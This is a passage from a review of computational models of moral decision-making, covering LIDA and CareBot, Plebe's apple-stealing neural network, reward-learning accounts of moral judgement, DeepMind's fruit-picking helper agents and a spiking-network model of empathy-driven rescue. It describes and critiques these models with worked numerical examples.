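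A rule in LIDA is therefore an objection that the agent can overcome in time, not a fixed limit. Wallach and colleagues expect a strong rule to prevail over a weak temptation and force the agent to think of a better proposal, but they also expect strong proposals to eventually prevail over weak objections. This plausibly describes how people talk themselves into copying software, but it would be a serious fault in an artificial moral agent whose rule was "thou shalt not kill". Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA itself is morally neutral, and that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering others' needs.

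With repeated use, a top-down rule can also become a bottom-up habit. If the agent often applies the rule against stealing to software, LIDA can form a new node that means roughly "don't copy software without a licence". The node becomes linked to unpleasant feelings and eventually prevents the proposal to copy from coming up at all.

Permission can become a habit in the same way. Some licences allow a second copy at home, and an agent that has approved such copying once, after deliberation, may learn to do it in a single cycle. The agent usually deliberates only when a situation is new, so it might seldom reconsider an early mistake. LIDA compares the result of each action with its prediction, and a mismatch attracts attention, but stolen software generally works as expected. The comparison would reveal the mistake only if the prediction had included something moral, such as the effect on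 the seller.

### What Franklin's group built

The Photoshop debate described what LIDA could do and was not a record of a running program. Franklin's group had a working predecessor, IDA, which found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty and included a form of deliberation. In 2010 parts of LIDA were running and others were only designs. LIDA could not mentalise, and the group had put off work on language. Wallach and colleagues wrote that the only way to tell whether a complete LIDA would have enough moral skill was to build and test it.

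By 2015 CareBot could make choices that take a single cycle. It could not deliberate, consult moral rules or try out the consequences of an action in its working memory, so it could not resolve the dessert case. Some of its safety came from much simpler limits: it moved slowly and could carry only light objects. Even for the case of the food and the call, Madl and Franklin say only that the delivery would "presumably" win. They do not report how often CareBot did the right thing.

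Madl and Franklin do have a sensible proposal for testing such robots. Before adding an ability, the programmers write a test for it, with acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. If a person falls, for example, the robot should call for help. If the programmers later teach the robot to recharge when its battery is low, they run all the old tests again before it works with patients, to check that it doesn't go off to recharge while someone is lying on the floor. Madl and Franklin suggest legal cases as a source of tests. The method would work equally well for a robot whose design isn't based on the brain.

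### A network that learned to leave apples alone

Plebe started from a view that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, that moral judgements depend essentially on emotions. He reasoned that a model of moral behaviour should therefore use the brain's circuits for emotion and value. Other researchers had already simulated some of these circuits. One model, GAGE, reproduced how gut feelings become attached to the long-term results of a choice. In *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (2014), Plebe added vision and taste so that his model could learn from events in a small world.

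The model consists of six sheets of simulated units, 1,588 in all.

| Simulated area | Units | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Visual relay in the thalamus | 24 × 24 | Passes on the scene and, a moment later, any face |
| Primary visual cortex | 22 × 22 | Responds to shapes and their positions |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 16 × 16 | Links what the model sees with how it tastes |
| Ventral striatum | 8 × 8 | Reinforces the value of pleasant tastes |
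| Amygdala | 8 × 8 | Links a scene with an angry face |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 12 × 12 | Compares the positive and negative values |

In the model, the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, exchanges signals with the ventral (lower) striatum. This loop represents how good an apple would be to eat. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex receives that value from the orbitofrontal cortex and a negative value from the amygdala.

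Each unit works out its activity from three sources:

activity = f(*a* × input from other areas + *b* × excitation from nearby units − *c* × inhibition from nearby units)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants, and the function *f* keeps the result within limits. The units repeat the calculation about ten times for each scene, until the sheet settles into a pattern.

The model learns by the Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together:

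new weight = (old weight + learning rate × activity of the unit × activity of the input) / (total of the unit's updated weights)

The division keeps the total constant, so when one connection gets stronger, others get weaker. Suppose a unit has two inputs, one for apples and one for crosses, each with a weight of 0.5. An apple appears, the unit and its apple input both have an activity of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The apple weight rises to 0.6 and the total to 1.1, so after the division the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. The rule does not calculate a reward prediction error. Good and bad enter the model only through its sensory inputs, as a pleasant taste or an angry face.

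Plebe trained the model in stages. After its visual area had developed, he showed the model apples and inedible crosses in all parts of the scene, along with their tastes. It chose to take the apple 60% of the time after 5,000 rounds of learning and 90% by the end of this stage. It chose to take the cross less than 5% of the time.

He then made the bottom right quarter of the scene somebody else's property. When an apple appeared there, a sad and angry face followed, and the amygdala, which had played no part until then, began to learn. By the end of this stage, the model took fewer than 1% of the forbidden apples but still more than 90% of the others.

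### What the apple result is worth

The figures are less impressive than they look, because Plebe used a fixed list to turn the model's activity into decisions. He first identified the ventromedial units that responded most distinctively to each of three situations: a free apple, a forbidden apple and a cross. When a new scene appeared, his program checked which of these groups was most active and looked up the action in the list, which assigned "take" to free apples and "leave" to forbidden apples and crosses.

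So the network learned to tell a forbidden apple from a free one, but Plebe supplied the instruction to leave the forbidden one alone. His conclusion that the model learned a moral rule in the form of an "imperative inhibition" therefore seems too strong. He could also have tested whether the model needed its emotional part by repeating the last stage without the angry face, but he reports no such run in the 2014 paper. If the ventromedial units had still learned to distinguish the two kinds of apple, by position alone, the emotional part would not have been needed.

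The task is also so small that one line of code could handle it, by ruling out any apple in the bottom right quarter. The result is therefore interesting only as a demonstration that a brain-like circuit can learn the distinction from experience. The model also does not represent ownership. As Plebe describes the training, the angry face follows whenever an apple appears in the forbidden quarter, whether or not the model selects the action of taking it. The model would learn the same thing if the owner's anger were unjustified.

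Plebe acknowledges most of this. He expected the model's contribution to moral science to be modest, called his ventral striatum a "crude simplification", and noted that he had left out the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus. In a longer version, *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour* (Plebe, 2015), he named the model MONE, for MOral Neural Engine, and described what it learns from the victim's angry expression as guilt. The model still dealt only with stealing food.

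### Brain evidence, range and tests

Plebe's model is closer to the brain. Its link between sight and taste reflects what neuroscientists have found in individual orbitofrontal neurons, and the role of its ventromedial area fits the evidence from patients with prefrontal damage. LIDA's designers have listed possible brain counterparts for its modules, but the design depends little on them. Wallach and colleagues count it as an advantage that a designer could replace one of LIDA's memory systems with a better one from another laboratory. This flexibility protects LIDA from mistakes about what a particular brain region does, but it also means that evidence about the brain places few limits on the design beyond those set by global workspace theory, which they admit may prove inadequate.

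As designed, LIDA covers far more situations than Plebe's model. It has a place for rules, feelings, memories and imagined outcomes, while Plebe's model could not represent a lie or a broken promise. The working programs differ much less. CareBot, the LIDA program, could fetch things and respond to calls in a world where its designers had supplied the knowledge it needed.

Plebe ran an experiment that could have failed, since the network might never have learned to separate the two kinds of apple. LIDA's claims about the timing of human thought can also be tested, but it is hard to see what would count against its account of moral decisions. Whether or not the agent steals, the account can attribute the result to the strength of the objection. A fair test of that account would fix the activation levels in advance and then compare the agent's choices with people's choices in new cases. For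 Plebe's model, one could damage the simulated ventromedial area and see whether the behaviour changes as it does in patients, though the model would first need a harder problem than the apple task.

*How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes nearest to such a comparison with patients. It reviews nine working systems and reports that Plebe concluded from the 2015 model that moral reasoning needs an intact amygdala and that weighing moral norms against drives such as hunger depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both conclusions agree with findings in people, but Plebe had assigned those roles to those regions when he designed the model, so the agreement is weak support for the model.

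Neither line seems to have gone much further. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, used LIDA to argue that consciousness has a function in most or all moral decisions, and CareBot followed four years later. Hajdas searched five databases for moral reasoning systems, using LIDA as one of the search terms, but the review includes no LIDA system after CareBot and no successor to MONE. The nine systems all used different architectures and had no shared benchmark, so each group had more or less started again. Other researchers have since returned to copying emotional circuits, using spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses like real neurons.

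## Reward learning in moral judgement and in trained agents

LIDA's designers set the strength of its feelings by hand, and Plebe gave his network a fixed list for turning its activity into actions. A reward learner needs neither, because it learns from experience how good each action is and tends to choose the best one. In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that people acquire many of their moral aversions this way.

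Cushman (2013) proposed replacing the dual-process account's contrast between emotion and reason with a distinction between valuing actions and valuing outcomes. Cushman argued that the calculating process must also involve feeling, because the fact that five is more than one moves nobody to act. The emotional process must also handle a good deal of information, since it reacts differently to pushing someone than to flipping a switch. In Cushman's account, one process makes hitting seem bad, while the other makes a broken nose seem bad and so counts against hitting only when a broken nose is likely to follow.

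### Two ways to value an action

Model-free learning stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every experience. The usual formula is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discounted value of the best next action − old value)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and a punishment counts as a negative reward. In Cushman's example, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the learner raises the value to 1.5. If nothing else follows the action, this implies a learning rate of about 0.29.

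The "best next action" term lets value spread from later steps to earlier ones. A learner in a maze first learns to value the last step before the exit, then the step before that, and so on back to the entrance. It learns to take the right route without any record of where the steps lead.

Model-based learning builds a causal model of the world and uses it to predict what each action would bring about:

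value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)

If an action leads to further choices, the learner has to search a branching tree of possibilities, which can take a lot of computation. This search lets it change its choice as soon as the facts change.

Rats seem to use both methods. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in eating and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, because the stored value of pressing has not changed. Under other conditions it stops, which requires some knowledge that the lever produces food.

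### The footbridge case in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman on the footbridge pushed other children five times when she was small. Each time, the other child cried and an adult got angry, for a reward of −10. If the value of pushing started at 0 and her learning rate was 0.2, the value of pushing fell to −2 after the first push, −3.6 after the second and about −6.7 after the fifth. Standing still has a value of 0, so the model-free method favours it by about 6.7 points.

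For the model-based method, count each death as −1 and suppose there is a 90% chance that the stranger's body would stop the trolley:

value of pushing = −1 + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.5

value of standing still = −5

Pushing scores 3.5 points higher than not pushing under this method. The two methods don't conflict in the switch dilemma, because flipping switches has rarely hurt anyone and its stored value is close to zero.

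Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes computational theories that settle such conflicts by adding the values together and converting the total into a probability. With two options, a standard way to do this is:

P(push) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where *d* is the total advantage of pushing. Here *d* is 3.5 − 6.7 = −3.2, which gives about a 4% chance that the woman pushes. If she had pushed only two children when she was small, *d* would be −0.1 and the chance about 48%. The sum puts deaths and scoldings on a single scale, and a designer would have to choose how many scoldings equal a death.

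Crockett adds a third system, named after Ivan Pavlov, of inborn reflexes to approach good things and to hold back or withdraw from bad ones. People can learn what to expect, but the response is fixed. In the footbridge dilemma, someone who anticipates a scream tends to freeze rather than push.

Cushman and Crockett also disagree about why people object more to a death that serves as a means than to one that is a side effect. Cushman suggests that using a man's body to stop a trolley requires the subgoal "harm a person", and that choosing such subgoals has usually ended badly. Crockett proposes that people stop following a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. If the man is standing on a side track, they can drop his death from their thinking and still count the five survivors. If his body has to stop the trolley, the survivors come after his death in the chain of events, so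 people drop them too.

The theory also offers a reason why poisoning someone seems worse than withholding an antidote. In Cushman's account, model-free values attach mainly to available actions and hardly at all to doing nothing, so condemning an omission requires model-based thought. Consistent with this, one brain-scanning study found that activity in the brain's control network rose with people's condemnation of harmful omissions but not with their condemnation of harmful actions.

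### Bodily reactions to pretend harm

If actions carry stored values, a harmless action should feel bad when it closely resembles a harmful one. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 people in three groups. The first group performed pretend attacks. They hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar movements with no victim, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

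The researchers used blood pressure and the heart's output to estimate resistance in the blood vessels, which rises when the vessels narrow under threat. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | While contemplating the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

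Everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. Even if people imagined an injury anyway, those who watched should have imagined it too, so the extra reaction in those who acted seems to come from performing the act. The two groups exposed to pretend harm reported equally bad moods afterwards.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The bodily analysis excluded 33 people because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings, and the difference between performing and watching only just reached significance. Someone about to swing a hammer at a real leg might also worry about the outcome, because they could miss the pipe. But the reaction did not detectably depend on whether the action came early or late in the fixed sequence, and a worry about causing injury would not apply to actions on a doll.

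The link to moral judgement is weaker. Across all three groups, people with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several (r = −0.32, 71 people). The correlation was largest among those who had only watched and not significant among those who had performed the attacks. With about 25 people in each group, these differences are weak evidence, but they leave open whether an aversion to performing the act causes the moral judgement.

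Cushman describes later questionnaires that give more direct support. People who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrifices, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How upset they said they would be to see a footballer break a leg predicted their verdicts weakly or not at all.

### Trading money for pain

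Crockett's group preferred to study choices with real consequences. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks given to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that the best description of these choices used separate weights for harm to oneself and harm to the other person. In a simple version of such a model, a person accepts extra shocks in exchange for money if:

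(1 − κ) × extra money > κ × extra shocks

Here κ measures aversion to harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a κ of 0.4 for their own pain and 0.5 for a stranger's would want at least 6.7 units of money to accept ten more shocks themselves, but at least 10 units to give those shocks to the stranger.

A drug study, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, found the same preference in two placebo groups, who paid about 10p more per shock to protect the other person than to protect themselves. Citalopram, which makes people less willing to approve of sacrifice in trolley-style dilemmas, made volunteers more averse to shocks for themselves as well as for others. This suggests that serotonin affects moral verdicts by changing how people react to harm in general.

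People's greater reluctance to harm strangers does not show that they care more about strangers than about themselves. In an online version with imaginary money and shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that participants chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks would go to someone else and 37% when they would go to themselves, so they took the money more than half the time in both cases. Volz and colleagues, in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017), confirmed that people give up money to avoid hurting a stranger, but found them unwilling to accept pain for the stranger's benefit. People seem to mind causing harm more than they value doing good, as one would expect if their aversion is to their own harmful actions.

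Crockett's group also scanned people during these choices and published the results in 2017. The dorsal (upper) striatum responded less to money earned from a stranger's pain than to money earned from the person's own pain. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a harmful choice would be and appeared to influence the value signals deeper in the brain. So the brain seems to place less value on money earned by hurting others from the start, and people may not have to suppress a full-strength temptation to take it.

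None of this evidence distinguishes between the two ways of learning. The experimenters told people exactly how many shocks each option would bring, so nobody had to learn anything, and model-based calculation could have produced all the choices.

### Learning from a stranger's pain

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, designed a task that does separate them. They analysed 9,792 choices that 36 people made in a scanner. On each trial a person chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to one of two coloured zones, but about 30% of the time it led to the other. There the person made a second choice, which produced either a shock or no shock. In some blocks the shocks counted towards the person's own total and in others towards a stranger's, and everyone knew that 10% of each total would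 be delivered at the end.

Rare trials distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone, where the stranger gets a shock. A model-free learner avoids the left picture next time because choosing it led to a shock. A model-based learner chooses it again because it is still the best way to avoid the yellow zone.

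People mixed the two methods. On a scale where 0 is purely model-free and 1 is purely model-based, they scored 0.55 when learning for themselves and 0.45 when learning for the stranger. The difference came from trials that followed a shock, when people were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves. Lockwood and colleagues argue that laziness is an unlikely explanation, because making less effort for the stranger should also have changed behaviour after trials without a shock. In the scans, the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active when people repeated a choice that had spared the stranger than when they abandoned one. This pattern appeared only when they were choosing for the stranger.

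The people who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several were also the most model-free when learning for the stranger (r = 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. But another result conflicted with the theory. Participants rated the wrongness of 23 violent acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If moral aversions come from stored action values, model-free learners should be especially sensitive to the unpleasantness of the act. Instead, several signs of model-free learning were associated with sensitivity to the suffering. Lockwood and colleagues reply that model-free learners respond directly to recent outcomes, so they might well be concerned about outcomes. This explanation is reasonable, but accepting it removes one of the clearer ways to test the theory. These analyses were also exploratory and used a small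 sample.

Ayars (2016) raises other objections in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* People learn to dislike many actions without judging them wrong. Someone who once burned a hand on a stove will avoid touching stoves, but won't think it immoral to touch one. So moral judgement needs something besides a negative stored value. Ayars also finds little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements, though the theory predicts they should. Cushman predicted that pushing someone with your hands should seem worse than pushing them equally hard with your buttocks, because most harmful pushes are done with the hands, and left this for others to test.

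Some evidence suggests that moral choices respond to past results. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* cites studies in which people came to rely more on cost-benefit reasoning or on moral rules, depending on which had worked out better for them. These studies show that people learn which strategy to use, but not that their dislike of pushing people was learned in the playground.

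Poisoning is a further problem for the theory. Few people have ever suffered for putting a powder in a drink, so the negative value has to attach to a more abstract action, such as "poison a person". Cushman allows this, but an action described that way already includes its outcome. The more abstract the description, the less difference there is between valuing the action and valuing its outcome.

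Researchers have found no brain system dedicated to morality, and *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, holds that there is none for moral values either. But *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* (2021) found brain activity related to the negative value people place on harming a particular person in moral choices and not in financial ones. Activity related to the number of lives saved was not specific to moral choices. If that result holds up, a general reward learner may reproduce how people weigh the number of lives saved more faithfully than how they weigh harm to a particular person.

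### Moral gridworlds and the cost of helping

Julia Haas, a philosopher and research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks the ability to attach value to things is a basic function of the mind, alongside reasoning and feeling. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Haas argues that this ability guides even where people look, and that it applies to abstractions such as justice as well as to food and fire. If morality rests on this ability, reward learning might give machines a moral capacity too.

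In a 2020 paper, Haas proposed "moral gridworlds", simple simulated worlds made of squares in which agents would learn to respond to moral considerations through reward. In the main example, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a game borrowed from behavioural economics, without being given a rule about fairness. The proposal was theoretical, so it left open how such an agent would behave and how anyone could tell a fair agent from one that had learned that fairness was profitable.

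Three years later, Haas and others at DeepMind took up the second problem in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023). They start with someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the volunteer stops turning up when the date moves to another site, we learn something about the motive. They propose that one agent acts more morally than another if its good behaviour holds up better as the cost rises, provided that it still responds sensibly to cost in non-moral matters.

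Their test world has two agents and two kinds of fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and can eat any fruit, but red and yellow fruit look the same to it. The short agent can eat only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees and picks fruit from shrubs in only 30% of its attempts. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it. To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, and the tall agent can't eat while crossing it.

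The short agent's only reward came from eating. The tall agent's reward also included a penalty for getting ahead:

tall agent's reward = reward from fruit − β × max(tall agent's recent reward − short agent's recent reward, 0)

"Recent reward" is a running total that shrinks by 2.5% at each step, so a fruit counts for half its value after about 27 steps. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 point, and the recent totals are 4 for the tall agent and 1 for the short one. On a step when the tall agent eats a fruit, it nets 0.25 points if β is 0.25 and loses 1.25 points if β is 0.75.

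The researchers trained tall agents with β set to 0.75 (agent A), 0.5 (B) and 0.25 (C) on deserts up to 15 squares wide and tested them on deserts up to 20 squares wide. Agent A consistently helped more than B as the desert grew. Agent C stopped helping once helping carried a penalty.

Mao and colleagues draw no moral conclusion from this because they did not run the other half of their test. Insensitivity to a change in the value of an action does not show that an agent is principled, since a rat that keeps pressing a lever when it is full is insensitive in the same way. Agent A might just be inflexible. The researchers doubted that their agents would behave differently if they removed the short agent from the world.

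Another doubt is that the reward formula penalises the gap between the agents, which the tall agent can close either by feeding its partner or by eating less itself. An agent that went hungry beside a hungry partner would avoid the penalty without helping anyone. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger built-in dislike of being ahead produces more persistent help in this world, which is useful but not very surprising.

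By 2026 Haas and colleagues were asking a similar question about large language models. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The distinction matters more for language models than for the fruit-picking agents, since a model trained on human writing can reproduce people's reasons as well as their verdicts. Testing whether an agent will sacrifice something to act well is hard to transfer to language models, because a model gives up nothing by recommending kindness in a chat. A tester would have to set up a task in which acting well interferes with a goal the model is pursuing.

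### What the agent is rewarded for

The learning rule does not specify what to reward, and human rewards are not a safe guide. Cushman cites evidence that the same reward circuits respond to approval for giving to charity and to the suffering of a rival. A model-based learner has the same problem. Cushman notes that it could be indifferent to other people's lives or could care far more about its reputation. Mao and colleagues had to write concern for the partner into the formula before any agent could act on it.

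Some critics think reward learning also favours consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that designers tend to end up with this view when they try to instil ethics by giving numerical values to the outcomes of actions.

One reply, from Cushman and Crockett, is that a model-free learner uses the stored value of pushing without predicting what this particular push would achieve, so it behaves much like a person who follows a rule against pushing. A designer can also penalise an act regardless of its outcome. Cushman notes that a reward could depend on having food in one's belly or on the act of putting it in one's mouth.

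This answers the objection that reward learning can't produce rule-like behaviour, but the resulting rule is weak. In the footbridge example, the stored value of −6.7 outweighs the benefit of saving five people. With ten people on the track, the model-based advantage of pushing rises from 3.5 to 8, and the woman will probably push. Many people might accept an exception for large numbers, but it is harder to accept that a few rewards could erase the rule. If her next three pushes each earned a reward of +10, the stored value would rise from −6.7 to about +1.4, and she would be inclined to push people for no reason. Crockett attributes rule-following only partly to the model-free system, and suggests that model-based simulation can retrain the stored values, which could correct a bad habit or undo a good one.

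Dargasz would keep moral obligations out of the reward for the agent's everyday task. In the main example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. It might knock people into the river, and others may already have fallen in. A reasoning module holds prioritized rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". When the robot misses an obligation, a human or group acting as "moral judge" corrects it, and the module adds or reorders rules. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to carry out the rescue, while a separate safety mechanism can block forbidden moves.

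Dargasz built a prototype that learned such rules from a simulated judge's feedback and acted on them in small simulated worlds with a bridge. Three rewarded pushes would not erase its rule against pushing people, because the rule is not a running average of past rewards. But if the judge's feedback ranks rescuing people above not pushing them, the prototype will knock one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, which Dargasz considers arguably justified.

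## A spiking neural network that copies the brain circuits of empathy

A reward learner helps others only if helping is rewarded, and in the designs so far a person has had to build in that reward. Mao and colleagues, for example, made their fruit-picking agent lose points for getting ahead of its partner. A group led by Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences hopes that affective empathy can supply the reward instead. In their design, another agent's distress activates the same simulated neurons as the agent's own distress, and the agent learns to do whatever makes them stop firing. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) presents an early version. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds conflicts between helping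 and the agent's own task.

### Sharing another person's pain

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues published the first fMRI study to compare people's own pain with their response to someone else's. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active both when volunteers felt a painful stimulus and when a signal indicated that another person was getting one. The somatosensory cortex, which registers where on the body something hurts, responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Many later studies found the same overlap. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) pooled 39 studies of people watching others in pain, with 1,112 participants.

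The overlap may also matter for behaviour. *Pain Mirrors* cites studies in which people with stronger responses in these regions were more willing to reduce somebody else's pain. It also cites studies in which a placebo painkiller weakened the response to other people's pain.

However, inferring shared pain from this overlap is a reverse inference, and neither region is specific to pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked for finer patterns of brain activity in 28 people. The volunteers felt painful heat on an arm or foot, and looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries as their own. One pattern across the brain distinguished high from low heat pain in every volunteer, and a second did the same for observed pain. Neither pattern did better than chance on the other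 kind of pain. The second pattern relied on areas involved in mentalising, including the temporoparietal junction.

This is serious evidence against a literal sharing of pain, but seeing a picture of a crushed finger and feeling a hot plate differ in more ways than whose pain it is. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, compared more similar situations. Their volunteers either received electric shocks or saw a cue that the experimenter was receiving one (she was only pretending). As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone hurt. In these people, a computer was less accurate at identifying whose shock it was from activity in pain-related brain regions. So some people may share pain more than others, and group averages could hide this difference.

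People may also share the unpleasantness of another person's pain more than the sensation. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 45 volunteers received a placebo painkiller for the right hand only. It did not specifically reduce their empathy for people with injured right hands, although there were signs of a general effect on empathy. This is fairly good news for machine designers, because an agent doesn't need to know what a broken arm feels like if it can register that it is bad.

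### Mirror neurons

Zhao and colleagues also rely on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (Kilner and Lemon, 2013) reviewed the direct recordings, in which, on average, about a third of the neurons sampled in one part of the monkey's premotor cortex behaved this way.

Most mirror neurons respond rather differently to performed and observed actions. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, analysed 240 mirror neurons in monkeys that grasped objects or watched an experimenter grasp them. Only 67 responded to the different grips in a similar order in both cases, though the population as a whole carried some shared information about grip.

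Grasping an object is also very different from feeling sorry for someone. Brain scans can't identify mirror neurons unambiguously, so researchers who study empathy in people usually measure activity in regions where they expect to find them. *There is only weak evidence that mirror neurons underlie human empathy* (Jarrett, 2019) reports that Soukayna Bekkali, Peter Enticott and colleagues reviewed 52 such studies. They found modest and inconsistent links with emotional and cognitive empathy, and no evidence that mirror neurons cause either. They also saw signs that positive results were more likely to be published. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes that these brain regions help people tell one type of grip from another but don't help them work out what somebody intends. The case for a mirror stage in a model of empathy is therefore much weaker than the case for shared unpleasantness.

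### How the network comes to share distress

The model's empathy module is a spiking network with three groups of neurons, for emotion, mirroring and perception.

The agent first learns from its own experience. It wanders around a grid, and when it runs into danger its emotion neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red. The mirror neurons fire 100 milliseconds after the emotion neurons, and the perception neurons fire later still. Connections between neurons that fire close together in time become stronger:

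change in connection strength = 0.5 × e^(−gap between spikes / 20 ms)

Two spikes 10 milliseconds apart add about 0.30 to the connection's strength, while two 100 milliseconds apart add only about 0.003, so most of the learning must come from neurons still firing when the next group starts.

Later the agent sees another agent turn red. The red activates the first agent's perception neurons, which activate its mirror neurons, which activate its emotion neurons. The first agent is now in the same internal state as when it was in danger itself.

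This second sequence runs in the opposite direction to the first, which creates a problem for the claim that the network copies the brain. In the standard form of the learning rule, a connection weakens if the receiving neuron fires before the sending one. Learning from emotion to perception would then weaken the connections the agent needs for empathy. Zhao and colleagues use only the strengthening half of the rule in this module, though they use both halves elsewhere in the network.

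The mirror neurons also serve little purpose in the grid world, since turning red is not an action anyone could imitate. A direct connection from perception to emotion would presumably work as well. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing the network without its mirror neurons.

### How relief becomes a reward

The emotion neurons suppress a group of dopamine neurons. Zhao and colleagues take this link from a 2024 study of persistent nerve pain, which found that cells in the anterior cingulate can indirectly reduce dopamine release in the midbrain. That study concerned an animal's own pain, so Zhao and colleagues are assuming that another's pain has the same effect.

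The agent works out a reward prediction error from the firing rate of its dopamine neurons:

error = dopamine firing rate − expected rate

empathy reward = 30 × error

new expected rate = old expected rate + 0.2 × error

total reward = task reward + empathy reward

Suppose, with invented numbers, the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 0.2 while the agent shares someone's distress and 0.8 when no one is distressed. If the agent has learned to expect 0.2, a rescue that raises the rate to 0.8 produces an error of 0.6 and a reward of 18.

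The same equations imply that the agent gets used to another agent's suffering. If the other agent stays in trouble, the expected rate soon falls to match the actual one, with the error halving about every three steps. After a while, the shared distress carries almost no penalty for the agent, and only the prospect of relief gives it a reason to help.

A second module chooses the moves. Its input is the agent's position and a number for shared distress, which is −1 if the emotion neurons are firing and 0 if they aren't. Each possible move has its own group of 50 neurons, and the agent makes the move whose group fires most. The module keeps a fading trace of which connections were recently active, and adjusts them according to the total reward:

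change in connection strength = total reward × change in the trace

Moves that lead to a high total reward therefore become more likely.

### The rescue experiment

In the main experiment, the agent earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses a point for every step. A square elsewhere on the grid turns the other agent green again, but going there usually means a longer trip.

Zhao and colleagues varied the agent's empathy by adding connections that inhibit its emotion neurons, and measured the level of empathy by how much these neurons still fired. They trained agents for 2,000 episodes and counted rescues in every block of ten. Once training had stabilized, the agent with 95% empathy helped in all ten episodes, the agent with 70% in five to nine, the agent with 45% in three to six, and the agent with 10% in none. One agent with no empathy walked on to its own goal four squares away,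 although the rescue square was only two away.

Distance mattered most for agents with moderate empathy, which helped mainly when the detour was short. Agents with at least 80% empathy helped almost regardless of how far they had to go.

Zhao and colleagues point out that people who score higher on an empathy questionnaire also give more weight to others when deciding whether to help. This finding agrees with the model's behaviour but only weakly supports the model. In the model, more empathy means more firing in the emotion neurons, which by design means a larger reward for relief, so the model could hardly have produced any other result.

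### Why helping comes first

The circuit makes relief rewarding but does not determine how it compares with the agent's own goal. Zhao and colleagues define the agent's altruistic preference as:

altruistic preference = empathy reward / (empathy reward + task reward)

They found that the agent starts to help when this value exceeds 0.473. With a task reward of 10, the relief has to be worth about 9 points, which requires an error of about 0.3. The designers chose a multiplier of 30, but the brain evidence gives no reason to prefer 30 to 15. With a multiplier of 15, the error would have to be about 0.6, and the agent in the invented example would be on the borderline.

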